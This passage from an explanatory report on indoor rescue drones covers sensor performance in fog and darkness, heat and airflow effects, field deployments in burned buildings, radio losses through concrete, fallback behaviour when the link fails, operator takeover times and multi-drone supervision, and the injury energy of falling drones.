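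### Which sensors still work

*Saranga* compared sensors on an obstacle 1 m away in artificial fog, artificial snow and darkness, and on different materials. The depth camera failed in fog. The lidar lost accuracy in fog and failed completely on a matte black surface. Soot was not tested, but the failure on matte black suggests that a burned room could be difficult for lidar even after the smoke has cleared. Radar worked in every condition and on every material except thin plastic film.

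Ultrasound worked throughout, with an average error of about 11 cm. The team tested only one model of each sensor, so another lidar might have done better.

The ultrasound drone then flew obstacle courses, completing 20 of 20 runs in near darkness and 18 of 20 in fog that cut camera visibility to less than 0.75 m. On a harder course that combined darkness, fog and artificial snow, it completed 16 of 22. This is a strong result for a small drone that costs about $400.

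However, ultrasound has a short range. The drone could detect obstacles only up to 1.66 m away, and it often didn't detect thin poles until they were less than 40 cm away. At 1 m/s, the drone then has less than half a second to react. On a sparse course, the success rate fell from 100% at 1 m/s to 73% at 2 m/s. The propellers also drowned out the echo of a pole a metre away, so the researchers fitted a foam shield and trained a neural network to pick out the echoes.

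Fog machines also don't reproduce the heat of a real fire. Sound travels at about 343 m/s at 20 °C and 387 m/s at 100 °C, so an ultrasonic sensor calibrated for 20 °C would measure a wall 1 m away as 89 cm away in 100 °C air. Underestimating the distance is safer than overestimating it, but nobody flew this drone in hot smoke.

Thermal cameras work in darkness and can see through some smoke, because they detect heat instead of visible light. But they need differences in temperature. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the winning team's account, reports that some caves were so even in temperature that a thermal camera could distinguish little.

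| Sensor | Helps with | Fails or weakens with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Darkness, some smoke | Even temperatures, glass | Gives no distances by itself |
| Lidar | Darkness, moderate dust | Thick smoke or fog, matte black surfaces, glass | Weight and power |
| Radar | Fog, dust, darkness | Thin plastic | Size, price and power |
| Ultrasound | Fog, darkness, glass | Thin poles, corners that deflect sound | Very short range, propeller noise |

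According to *Saranga*, ultrasound needs about 1/2,800 of the power that radar does. This saving barely changes the drone's total power use, because hovering takes more than 100 watts and radar would need only a few. Size and price are better reasons to leave radar out.

Radar looks like the best addition for a larger drone, but it may not be enough in heavy smoke. The Swedish drone carried both radar and lidar, yet COLLARIS2 lists obstacle avoidance in heavy smoke as unreliable. Its findings combine both trials, so they do not show whether the radar itself failed.

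### Heat, pressure and moving air

A drone can fly towards a fire without its pilot knowing how hot the air is. COLLARIS2 warns that the drones in its trials cannot measure the surrounding air temperature, which could lead to damage or a crash. A thermal camera shows how hot surfaces are, but the air in front of them may be hotter or cooler.

Hot air also gives less lift. At 100 °C, air is about a fifth less dense than at 20 °C, so to hover with the same weight, the rotors have to turn about 13% faster and use about 13% more power. That would cut a ten-minute flight to just under nine minutes. Heat may affect the electronics sooner. Shield AI found that Nova 2's processor slowed down in the desert. COLLARIS2 gives no temperature at which its drones failed.

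Changes in air pressure can make a drone fly at the wrong height. Many drones estimate altitude with a barometer, because pressure falls by about 12 pascals for every metre of height. COLLARIS2 found that air conditioning can disturb this reading indoors. If a fan raises the pressure in a stairwell by 24 pascals, a drone that relies on its barometer will calculate that it has dropped 2 m, and may climb into the ceiling. A downward-facing distance sensor can correct the error, but over a staircase or a pile of rubble it measures the height above the steps or rubble, not above the floor.

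The drone's own air causes trouble near surfaces. Close to the floor, the air below the rotors cannot escape freely and the lift increases. A standard approximation for a single rotor is:

$$\frac{T}{T_0} = \frac{1}{1-\left(\frac{R}{4z}\right)^2}$$

Here *T* is the lift near the floor, *T*₀ the lift in open air, *R* the rotor's radius and *z* its height. At a height of one radius the rotor gains about 7% more lift, and at two radii less than 2%. A steady gain is easy to correct, but at the edge of a table only some of the rotors gain lift, and the drone tilts.

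A ceiling is more dangerous than a floor. The rotors draw air from the narrow gap above them, the pressure there falls, and the drone rises. The pull gets stronger as the gap closes, so a small error in height can make the propellers hit the ceiling. Near a wall, air that bounces back can push the drone unevenly. A drone in a cramped, damaged room may be close to the floor, ceiling and a wall at once.

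### What German teams found in burned buildings

The German Rescue Robotics Center brings together researchers, companies and fire brigades, and sends a task force to real emergencies. Its reports are some of the best public evidence on indoor flights in damaged buildings, although pilots steered the drones.

*Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall* (Surmann, Slomma and colleagues, 2021) describes a mission in Berlin after a fire in February 2021 burned through a metalworking factory of about 5,000 square metres. Nobody was allowed in, and up to 30 cm of possibly contaminated water on the floor ruled out ground robots.

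The team first photographed the hall from above and built a 3D model, which they used to measure the roof hatches. The hatches measured 1 by 2.3 m, wide enough for drones about 60 cm across. When a drone reached them, the pilots saw that the fire had bent the metal, leaving the openings much narrower and some of them impassable.

The drone's camera could not look up, so a second drone hovered above the hatch to guide the first one back out. As the second drone came closer, the air from its rotors made the lower drone unstable. Radio dropouts had already cut short the first attempt, so the pilots moved to a neighbouring roof. For safety, they took the drone only 1.5 m into the hall.

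For openings too narrow to fly through, they lowered a camera from a drone on a 1.5 m rope. This gave them 20 minutes of video from all parts of the site, though much of it was blurred. Where a team only needs pictures from just inside an opening, a camera on a rope may be better than an autonomous drone.

Smaller drones got much further in Essen in 2022, after a fire had burned out 39 flats. Surmann, Daun and colleagues report in *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments* that a drone weighing less than a kilogram examined five flats in one flight of four and a half minutes, in a part of the building where the stairs had collapsed. In less damaged parts, a ground robot took about 45 minutes for each of two flats. The ground robot was also making a precise 3D model, so the times are not quite comparable, but the drone was far faster for a first look.

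Little can be learned from either mission about flying during a fire. The Berlin police asked for help eleven days after the fire there broke out, and the Essen flights began after firefighters had put out the flames. The drones encountered cables, bent metal and soot, but not thick smoke or great heat.

*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes a third case, at a chemical plant where workers found explosive gas in a reactor two weeks after a fire in November 2024. An indoor drone was meant to give the operators of a ground robot a second view of a valve, but the fire brigade called off the flight because the radio signal did not get through the building. The ground robot opened the valve without the drone.

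The researchers on that mission had built a box of sensors and computers for the ground robot, with lidar, thermal cameras and software to help it navigate. They removed the box, partly because the radio link could not carry its data and partly because it had no protection against water and corrosive air. The air in the plant damaged even the seals and tracks of the robot, which was built for rough conditions. An autonomous drone depends on similar sensors, and sealing them adds weight.

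### Drones in the Subterranean Challenge

The Subterranean Challenge final took place in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. Eight teams with real robots each had an hour to find 40 objects along an 880 m course of tunnels, city-like rooms and caves. The organisers added dust, narrow passages and obstacles that moved or fell.

Two teams' accounts describe four drone flights in the scored round, and none of them ended as planned.

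| Drone | Time in the air | Distance | How the flight ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech-led team, "red" | 3 min | 69 m | Hit a ground robot |
| Czech-led team, "green" | 5 min 10 s | 119 m | Hit a metal rod sticking out of a wall |
| Czech-led team, "blue" | 22 min 25 s | 304 m | Hovered behind false obstacles in its map until the battery ran out |
| CERBERUS | Not given | Not given | Explored the starting area instead of the course, and a safety pilot landed it |

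The "red" drone had software to avoid other robots, but its team had switched it off because two robots could block each other in a tight corridor. The CERBERUS drone went the wrong way because of how its team had set it up. Better preparation could have prevented both failures.

The other two are harder to fix. The "green" drone's lidar hit thin objects such as poles, but many more beams passed through the same map cells and hit the wall behind, so the software erased the obstacle, much as it can with glass. The planner then drew a path through the pole. Ropes and cables disappeared from the map in the same way, which is worrying for a drone meant for burned or collapsed buildings.

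The cells also made gaps look narrower, because the software marks a whole cell as solid even if a wall takes up only part of it. With the team's 20 cm cells, a 90 cm gap could lose almost 20 cm on each side and appear little more than 50 cm wide. Smaller cells would help with both problems, but they take more computing time.

The "blue" drone failed in a straight, featureless corridor. Its position estimate drifted, the map became distorted, and every route out appeared blocked, so the drone kept hovering.

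*System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), also from the Czech-led team, reports that in earlier rounds drones repeatedly failed to get through doors, and one crashed and burned during autonomous exploration.

*Aerial Field Robotics* (2024), a survey, reports that almost every team brought drones but only one, Explorer, relied on them heavily and scored a third of its points with them. The winning team, CERBERUS, scored all 23 of its points with four-legged robots. Short flight times were one reason drones were not used more. According to *CERBERUS* (2022), the team's collision-tolerant drones flew for five to six minutes and its larger ones for eight to ten. There appears to be no public count of how many drones the teams flew and lost in total.

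Some of these weaknesses have shrunk since 2021. Radar can now supplement lidar on a research drone, small drones have flown through fog and darkness, and Schleich and colleagues got consumer drones to fly through a door. Software can also detect when lidar has too little to measure in a corridor. But no team seems to have flown a newer drone through the same course, so it is hard to say how much the overall loss rate has improved.

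### Training on realistic scenes

Drones that steer with neural networks need training images from the places where they will fly, but few exist from disaster sites. For *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs*, Voigt and Surmann (2026) collected footage in ten settings, including mines, a fire training centre and old industrial sites, to train a small drone to turn towards open space after losing its radio link.

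The researchers used 156 videos, just over two hours in total. A pilot flew a 425-gram drone along the route out of each place while a camera recorded in every direction. They could then cut out a view at any angle and calculate the correct turn. For example, they labelled a view facing 30 degrees to the left of the route "turn 30 degrees right". From 11,058 frames, they made about 181,000 training pictures.

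On test images, the network's heading was off by 10 degrees on average. Over 5 m, an uncorrected error of that size would take the drone almost 90 cm off course, but the drone can correct its heading from new images as it flies. The largest errors occurred when the network mistook bright reflections for openings or when a plain scene had several ways out. Reflections from wet floors and broken glass could cause similar errors in a damaged building.

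The researchers then used the network to steer a different drone through a laboratory, including a doorway, that was not in the training data. However, the network ran on an external computer connected to the drone over Wi-Fi. The test shows that the steering can work, but the drone could not yet use it without that connection.

The dataset does not prove that realistic scenes are better for training, because the researchers did not train a second network on ordinary rooms for comparison. The test images made up only a tenth of the set, and the paper does not describe reserving whole locations for testing. Some test images may therefore show the same tunnels as the training images, which would make the test easier.

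Voigt and Surmann's recordings do not include the hardest scenes. They had no access to collapsed buildings, and they leave smoke, dust and water spray to future work. Where the law did not allow flying, they recorded by hand with a tripod.

Other training sets have similar gaps. CERBERUS labelled about 40,000 pictures to train its robots to recognise objects, but removed those with heavy smoke or dust. Lichtenfeld and colleagues point out that burned and deformed objects are rare in existing training data, and they expect this to make recognition worse.

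### From test sites to a real collapse

Simulation results carry over least well to real flights. The Czech-led team also entered the Subterranean Challenge's simulated contest, using a virtual copy of the same drone. The team came second, drones were its best robots, and one flew 3,560 m in a single run. In the real cavern, the team came sixth and its three drones flew 492 m in total. Part of the difference is that the simulated worlds were often larger. But the simulated drones also had almost unlimited computing power, and vibration and gusts did not affect their motion sensor.

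Tests at physical sites give better evidence, especially for single problems. A drone that cannot get through a doorway in a training hall will not get through one in a burned flat, but a drone that succeeds in the hall may still fail in the flat. Cella and colleagues designed their drone for partly destroyed buildings but describe their test locations as controlled and simplified. Schleich and colleagues tested theirs in a laboratory, a training hall and outdoors, and next plan to let rescuers try it in a simulated operation.

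A real collapse combines problems that tests usually separate. Smoke may hide a cable that would have been missing from the map anyway, while warm air shortens the flight and a draught changes the measured height. Tests also differ from real rescues in who operates the robots. Surmann and colleagues note that in rescue robot competitions the developers do this themselves, outside any realistic chain of command. Researchers also operated the robots in the task force's own missions, so even these don't show how well a fire crew would manage alone.

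There is no public failure rate for autonomous drones in buildings that have actually burned or collapsed. The Swedish and Austrian trials and the German missions all relied on pilots, and none has a published failure rate.

COLLARIS2 (2025) counts a drone system as mature if it completes more than 80% of its missions. A drone would have to complete 14 missions in a row to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 80%. That is feasible in a test programme but harder in real disasters, where the German task force reported only three selected missions over about a year. The criterion also applies only "if operational conditions are met", so a drone whose instructions rule out heavy smoke could pass without flying in it.

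## How a person keeps or loses control

The operator of an indoor drone usually cannot see it and depends on the radio link. They are in control only while they can start or stop the drone's actions in time to affect the outcome. They can lose that control in three ways.

A pilot can lose control of a drone if the radio link fails. For example, the picture may freeze when the drone flies up a concrete stairwell and turns into a corridor. At the German chemical plant, the fire brigade called off the indoor flight because the signal did not get through the building.

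Even when the link works, the operator may have too little time to intervene. If a drone is flying down an office corridor at 1 m/s and its sensors miss a glass partition 3 m ahead, the operator has three seconds to notice a faint reflection in the video, realise that the drone won't stop, and send a stop command.

The drone may also carry out its task as programmed but not as intended. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated ground robot exploring tunnels. Near the end of one run, the robot reached a junction and took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short one it hadn't. The link worked and the robot kept moving, so there was no obvious sign of a fault, and only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake. The same can happen with a drone indoors. Cella and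 colleagues' drone had a safety margin too wide for the doorways, so it explored the corridor and never entered the rooms. An operator who had asked for a search of the whole floor might have thought the search was complete.

### Why buildings block radio

Radio waves spread out as they travel, so a receiver twice as far away picks up a quarter of the power. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB means a tenfold drop in power. In open air, the loss is:

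$$L = 20\log_{10}(d) + 20\log_{10}(f) - 27.55$$

Here *d* is the distance in metres and *f* the frequency in megahertz. A building adds to this loss because concrete absorbs some of the wave and reflects some. Steel reinforcement and metal-coated windows reflect still more.

The signal loss through a concrete wall or floor is uncertain. *Experimental Analysis and Modeling of Penetration Loss for Building Materials* (2024) reports measurements through a concrete slab that fit a straight line of 9.83 dB plus 0.95 dB per gigahertz. A standard model for mobile phone networks gives 5 dB plus 4 dB per gigahertz. At 5.8 GHz, a band many drones use, the slab line gives a loss of about 15 dB and the standard model about 28 dB. The paper suggests that the standard's values come from real sites with concrete of a different thickness.

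In this example, an operator stands in the street, 20 m from a concrete block of flats. The drone is in a third-floor room, 10 m behind the outer wall and 9 m higher than the controller. The straight path from controller to drone is about 31 m long. It enters through the outer wall one storey below the drone, passes up through a floor and crosses one inner wall. The table is based on the assumptions that all three barriers are concrete slabs and that the measured line also holds at 2.4 GHz, the other common drone band.

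| | 2.4 GHz | 5.8 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Open-air loss | 70.0 dB | 77.6 dB |
| Three slabs, measured line | 36.3 dB | 46.0 dB |
| Total, measured line | 106.3 dB | 123.6 dB |
| Three slabs, standard model | 43.8 dB | 84.6 dB |
| Total, standard model | 113.8 dB | 162.2 dB |

If the transmitter sends 100 milliwatts and the receiver needs a trillionth of a watt, the link can tolerate a loss of 110 dB. At 2.4 GHz, the link would barely work according to the measured line but fail according to the standard model. At 5.8 GHz, it would fail according to both. In open air, the 2.4 GHz signal would travel about 2 km before losing 106 dB.

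The signal may come in through a window or bounce up a stairwell, and can then lose much less strength than it would along a straight line. Reflections can also cancel each other out, so a drone may lose its signal in one spot and regain it a few centimetres away.

*Measurements of Building Attenuation in 450 MHz LTE Networks* (2024) lists another factor, the angle at which the signal meets the building. It also cites earlier measurements in which the signal from phone masts rose by 6 dB between the first and second floors and by 2 dB per floor above that. Upper floors are more likely to have a clear line to the mast. An operator in the street is less likely to have a clear line to the drone. Moving to a window or roof across the road, as the German team did in Berlin, can often help more than buying a stronger transmitter.

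### Relays and cables

A relay is a second radio placed partway along the route. It receives the signal and resends it at full power, so each leg has to overcome only its own loss. In the example, with a relay just inside the third-floor window, the 22 m leg to the street would lose about 67 dB, plus the loss through the window glass. The 10 m leg to the drone would cross one inner wall and lose about 72 dB. Both losses are far below the 106 dB of the direct path.

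A person or machine has to put the relay in place. BRINC lands one drone as a relay for the next, which ties up the first drone and drains its battery. Rescuers can leave a relay at a doorway, but only one they can safely walk to. If the relay fails, every drone beyond it loses its link at once.

A cable gets round the walls altogether. A thin optical fibre can carry video and commands, and a copper cable can also carry power. The difficulty is friction at corners. If the drone drags the cable in from the entrance, the tension grows with every turn:

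$$\frac{T_{\text{drone}}}{T_{\text{entrance}}} = e^{\mu\theta}$$

Here *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *θ* is the total angle of the turns in radians. With a coefficient of 0.3 and four right-angled corners, the drone has to pull with 6.6 times the tension at the entrance. A spool on the drone solves this, because the cable then lies still on the floor, but the spool adds weight. Fire can still burn through the cable, a closing door can cut it, and the drone's propellers can catch it on the way back.

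### What the drone does when the link fails

Designers first have to choose how long the drone waits before it treats the link as lost. A signal can return after the drone moves a few centimetres, so reacting to every half-second gap would keep interrupting the search. But if the drone waited ten seconds while moving at 1 m/s, it would fly 10 m with nobody in control.

After that, the drone follows its fallback behaviour. There are four basic options, and each puts the risk in a different place.

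| Fallback | Risk to the drone | Risk to people inside | Risk to the team outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Drifts into a wall or runs out of battery | Spinning propellers stay in the room, and the drone may come down later without warning | Gets no new information while it waits |
| Land | May come down in water, fire or rubble | May land on someone lying on the floor or block a way out | May have to go in and fetch it, or lose its recordings to an opponent |
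| Return | Needs a correct map, open doors and enough battery | Flies past them a second time | May meet the drone in a doorway or mistake it for a hostile one |
| Continue | May go deeper and never come back | Nobody can call it away from them | Does not know where it is or when to expect it |

Hovering is a good choice for the first few seconds after the link drops, because the link may recover, but it only postpones the decision about what to do next. Landing ends the flight soonest and suits an empty building. The descent has to be controlled, because cutting the motors above a person would drop the drone on them.

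Returning home is often the safest option outdoors, where a drone typically climbs to a preset height before flying back. Indoors, that climb would send it into the ceiling. An indoor drone has to retrace its route on its own map, which drift can distort, as happened to the "blue" drone in the Subterranean Challenge.

A short retreat depends much less on the map. The drone has usually just passed whatever blocked the signal, so flying back a metre or two through the last doorway may remove a whole wall from the radio path, which would strengthen the signal by about 12 dB in the example. A rescue drone could sensibly hover briefly, go back to the last place with a good signal, and land there if the link does not return. No public study seems to compare these options in real buildings.

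### Whether autonomy cures a lost link

Supporters of autonomy would choose the fourth option. They argue that losing the link is dangerous only because most drones need constant instructions, and a drone that can finish the search alone does not need them. Cushman reports that Shield AI designed its quadcopters to make decisions after losing communications.

In *GLIDE*, Farrell, Li and Christensen (2025) make a similar case for rescue. In collapsed buildings and tunnels, obstacles block or delay the signal, and a delay in either the commands or the video can make precise steering impossible. Their drones detect victims with an onboard computer and send messages of less than a kilobyte instead of a video stream. If the connection drops, the drones store their detections and send them when it returns. They demonstrated the system outdoors, with satellite positioning and a self-driving golf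 cart, but have not tested it behind concrete.

Short messages can also get through more walls. The power a receiver needs is roughly proportional to the data rate, so video at 5 megabits a second needs about 5,000 times as much power as messages at 1 kilobit a second. That difference is 37 dB, slightly more than the loss through the three slabs in the example at 2.4 GHz. In principle, a drone with a separate slow channel could lose its video link and still receive an order to stop.

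The objection is that autonomy lets the search continue without restoring human control. A remotely piloted drone at least stops exploring when it loses its link, but an autonomous one may go on into the next room. An order to withdraw cannot reach it, even when a negotiator has just persuaded a gunman to come out if the drone leaves, or a trapped man has panicked and is trying to knock it down. Nor can anyone correct a badly set task, such as a search that skips every bedroom.

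How serious this is depends on what the drone could do while alone and what would happen if nobody searched. The Pentagon's wording on human judgment does not settle that question, because it concerns the use of force. An unarmed drone can do much less harm than an armed one, but at 1 m/s with ten minutes of battery it could still fly 600 m, enough to pass through dozens of rooms.

Before the flight, the operator can set limits, such as confining the drone to one floor or requiring it to return to radio range every two minutes. Returning uses up flight time but limits how long the operator is unable to recall the drone. With such limits, letting the drone continue out of radio range seems reasonable when the people inside are probably waiting for rescue, but it is much harder to justify when they may shoot at it or at each other.

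### How quickly a person can take over

A working link is only useful if the operator can respond in time. The best measurements of response time come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle and then alert the driver. Takeover time is the time between that alert and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how control passes between drivers and automated cars. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Manufacturers' reports on real cars gave a shorter average of about 1.1 seconds. Some drivers respond much more slowly than average, so a system designed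 around the average leaves many people too little time. Drivers generally do better with more time, though a very early alert can seem like a false alarm.

Radio and software delays add to the operator's reaction time. In Schleich and colleagues' system from the University of Bonn, the drone takes about half a second to respond to a command, and the operator sees the movement on the screen 344 milliseconds later. An operator who needed 2.72 seconds to react would therefore stop the drone about 3.6 seconds after something went wrong. At 1 m/s, the drone would have flown 3.6 m by then, roughly the width of a living room, and at 2 m/s twice as far. A drone operator may also need longer to react than a driver, who can look up and see the road.

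A person who responds quickly may still choose the wrong action. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed videos of simulated drone flights to 400 people recruited online, with no flying experience required. Each flight ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a damaged propeller. The participants had ten seconds of warning and then seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as going up or landing at once.

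With only a beep as a warning, participants chose correctly 49% of the time. Highlighting the relevant readings on the screen raised this to 51%, and adding a spoken explanation raised it to 57%. Participants said they had run out of time in only about 3% of cases, so the main problem was working out what to do. In some scenarios, the extra information led participants to choose wrongly. For example, when they learned that a propeller was damaged, many chose to land, although an icon on the screen showed that landing there was impossible.

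Trained pilots would presumably do better, and these flights were outdoors. But the participants had a total of 17 seconds, and few indoor emergencies would allow that much time unless the drone stopped and hovered first. This is a good reason to make the drone stop before it signals the operator for help.

Another approach is to give the operator fewer choices. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 274 people, in which software greyed out some of the six actions as unsafe. The software always left the correct action available, except in the last round, when every action led to a crash. People were measurably more accurate only when the software left a single action, not when it left two or four. People left with a single action also felt less responsible for the crash in the last round.

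A person who is left with only one button to press adds little to the software's decision. If the software is wrong, they can correct it only by refusing to press the button.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports that people watching autonomous ground and air vehicles rated their own awareness higher with touch alerts, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual alerts alone, and their workload did not rise. Touch alerts could therefore help an operator who is looking at a video feed, although feeling more aware may not lead to better decisions.

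Trouble can also start after a successful intervention, when the person hands control back. Some drones steer with a neural network that keeps a memory of recent movements, and an override fills that memory with movements the network did not produce. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) tested this in simulation. In one test, a supervisory program sometimes stepped in as a conflict developed. The overrides reduced an ordinary network's successes by about 47%, compared with 24% to 38% for networks designed for interruptions. In another test, with 40 flights per design interrupted by a person, the networks designed for interruptions also performed better. An operator who nudges a drone away from a cable may therefore need to keep watching after handing back control.

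### Trusting the drone too much

People who watch a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and have followed its wrong advice. In one experiment, 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. Checking whether a drone has searched a room may mean replaying video or comparing its map with a floor plan when the team wants to go in.

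Professionals can also rely too much on AI recommendations. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a test in which airline pilots had to choose a diversion airport. Hanover looked attractive but was running out of capacity. Pilots who received an AI recommendation were six times as likely as the others to choose Hanover without considering the traffic. This estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 39), so the true effect could be small or absent.

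Experience with the particular machine seems to help. In Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study, each person could intervene once per run by giving the robot a new waypoint. The 11 novices intervened earlier than the others, often when the robot would have freed itself, and the robot did not explore statistically significantly more with their help than it did alone. Intermediate and experienced people did better overall than the robot alone. Yet the novices were about as confident as the experts, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 against the experts' 6.8. There were only five experts, and not everyone gave a confidence rating.

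Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. That works when the software can detect that it is stuck. It would not have worked in the tunnel the robot had already explored, because nothing would have caused the software to classify the choice as a problem.

In *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026), people watched an autonomous drone system under disturbances and could trigger an emergency landing. The strength of the disturbance affected whether they triggered it but had no notable effect on how fast they reacted. If people judge danger by how unsteady a drone looks, they may intervene when it wobbles harmlessly in a draught but not when it flies smoothly past a room they wanted searched.

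### One person watching several drones

Rescue teams would like one operator to run several drones, because a building has many rooms and a team has few pilots. Researchers estimate the possible number with a measure called fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{activity time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Activity time is how long a drone keeps working usefully after the operator has attended to it, and interaction time is how long the operator spends attending to it. If each drone needs 10 seconds of attention every minute, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can control, is 6.

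This is too optimistic, because several drones can need help at once. If five such drones run into trouble independently, two or more need attention at the same moment about 20% of the time. Inside a building the problems may not be independent, since smoke in one corridor can affect every drone there. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) found that counting the time drones spend waiting cut the predicted number per operator by up to 67%, mainly because the operator had lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the number fell by 36%. A 67% cut would reduce a fan-out of 6 to two drones, and a 36% cut would reduce it to about four.

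In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how many drones one person can supervise. Six experienced drone pilots each wore a mixed-reality headset and supervised groups of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting the outsides of five buildings. The researchers paused the simulation and asked the pilots, for example, how many drones had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
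|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots still got more done with more drones. The totals work out at about 198 points out of 532 with five drones, 382 with ten and 482 with 15. The figure per drone was lower with 15, perhaps partly because there was little left to inspect. But the pilots knew much less about their drones once they had ten. They rerouted drones to improve the search when they had five, but with 15, several left the work to the software and reacted only to alerts. One pilot said that five would be comfortable and ten "pushing it".

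Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can manage five to ten drones. For a damaged building, five looks safer than ten, but even five may be too many. The drones in their study flew planned routes around the outside of known buildings, and software kept the others safe while a pilot steered one by hand.

The number of drones can also change during a flight, as drones lose their links, land or come back into range. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Viewers were less accurate when the number of drones rose by eight or more from one clip to the next. They reported a higher workload even after a small decrease than when the number had stayed the same. The result suggests that a display should not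 bring back several lost drones at once, although watching coloured dots is far simpler than directing a search.

One operator can supervise many more robots if they don't have to follow each one. *GURU* (2026) recounts field studies for DARPA in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots. Their measured workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold. An operator in that position may be able to direct the group towards a building, but is unlikely to notice one drone hovering over an injured person.

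### The Bonn system

Schleich and colleagues designed their system for one operator to supervise several low-cost DJI drones indoors. The drones' software runs on their remote controls, which connect over Wi-Fi to a ground station. There the operator sees all the drones, their video and a shared 3D map.

The operator can give a drone a list of waypoints or steer it with a gamepad. Direct steering is impractical because the operator sees the result of a command 839 milliseconds after giving it. The operator therefore moves a virtual target, which responds at once, through the map, and the drone follows it. Wi-Fi accounts for only 4.5 milliseconds of the delay.

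A safety pilot must also clear each drone for autonomous flight at its remote control, and can take over at any time by moving the sticks. The fleet therefore needs more people than the one operator at the ground station. The safety pilot is a sensible precaution, but reduces the staff savings that make such a system attractive.

The design also depends on the radio link between each drone and its remote control. If a wall cuts that link, the drone loses the software that was steering it and has only DJI's built-in functions left. DJI's video stream consists mostly of changes to the previous picture and rarely includes a complete one, so even a short dropout that loses a complete picture can make the video useless for a minute or more. The researchers re-encode the stream before sending it on to the ground station, which protects the Wi-Fi connection but not the one through the walls.

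The tests covered the drones' technical performance. In five flights to five targets, the drone held its position to within 4.7 cm on average. That figure is based on the drone's own position estimate, so it would not include any drift in that estimate. The drone also passed through a door and steered around traffic cones. Three drones flew at the same time in a training hall and produced a joint map.

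Schleich and colleagues did not measure how quickly operators noticed a problem, how often operators chose the right response, or how their workload changed with a second or third drone. They also report no test in which a drone lost its link. Their planned study with rescuers could provide the missing data on operators, but link loss needs a separate test in a building with concrete walls.

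## How people in the building can be hurt

An indoor drone can injure people by hitting them, cutting them with its propellers, or setting off another hazard such as a battery fire. Loss of control makes all of these more likely, but a drone can also hurt someone while under its operator's full control. COLLARIS2 warns that walls, furniture and people are very close to a drone indoors.

### Flying and falling

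The energy of a moving drone depends on its mass *m* and speed *v*:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A 1-kilogram drone flying at 2 m/s carries 2 joules (J). If its motors stop at a height *h*, it falls and arrives with:

$$E = mgh$$

Here *g* is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². If the drone falls from 2.5 m, about ceiling height, it hits the ground with 24.5 J, roughly 12 times its energy in slow flight. It lands at 7 m/s, much faster than most drones fly indoors.

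An emergency stop that cuts the motors makes the drone fall, which can be more dangerous than letting it continue slowly. It is usually safer for the drone to hover, move away from anyone below, and then descend under power. Cutting the motors makes sense when the propellers are already touching someone, because the blades are then likely to do more harm than a short fall.

*Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* describes an autonomous quadcopter that climbed out of control once its propellers had lost enough of their blades. This happened consistently at about 30% damage and occasionally at 15%, but at 10% the drone flew almost as well as an undamaged one. A drone that has clipped a few door frames could therefore be close to losing control while still flying almost normally.

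The energy with which a falling drone hits someone also depends on whether they are standing or lying down. A drone 2.5 m above the floor falls about 0.8 m before it hits a standing person's head, but nearly 2.5 m before it hits someone lying down.

| Drone | Flying at 2 m/s | Falling 0.8 m | Falling 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hornet, 35 g | 0.07 J | 0.3 J | 0.9 J |
| Skydio R10, 785 g | 1.6 J | 6.2 J | 19.3 J |
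| Example drone, 1 kg | 2.0 J | 7.8 J | 24.5 J |
| Lemur 2, 1.5 kg | 3.0 J | 11.8 J | 36.8 J |

A stairwell is worse than a room. The 1-kilogram drone would arrive with 88 J after falling 9 m, or about three storeys.

### The US limits for flight over people

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how badly a drone flying over people may injure them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), any injury from a Category 2 drone must be less severe than one caused by a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy (14.9 J). For Category 3, the figure is 25 foot-pounds (33.9 J). Category 1, which covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams), has no energy limit. The online edition, eCFR's *Category 3 operations*, still gave the 25 foot-pound limit in June 2026.

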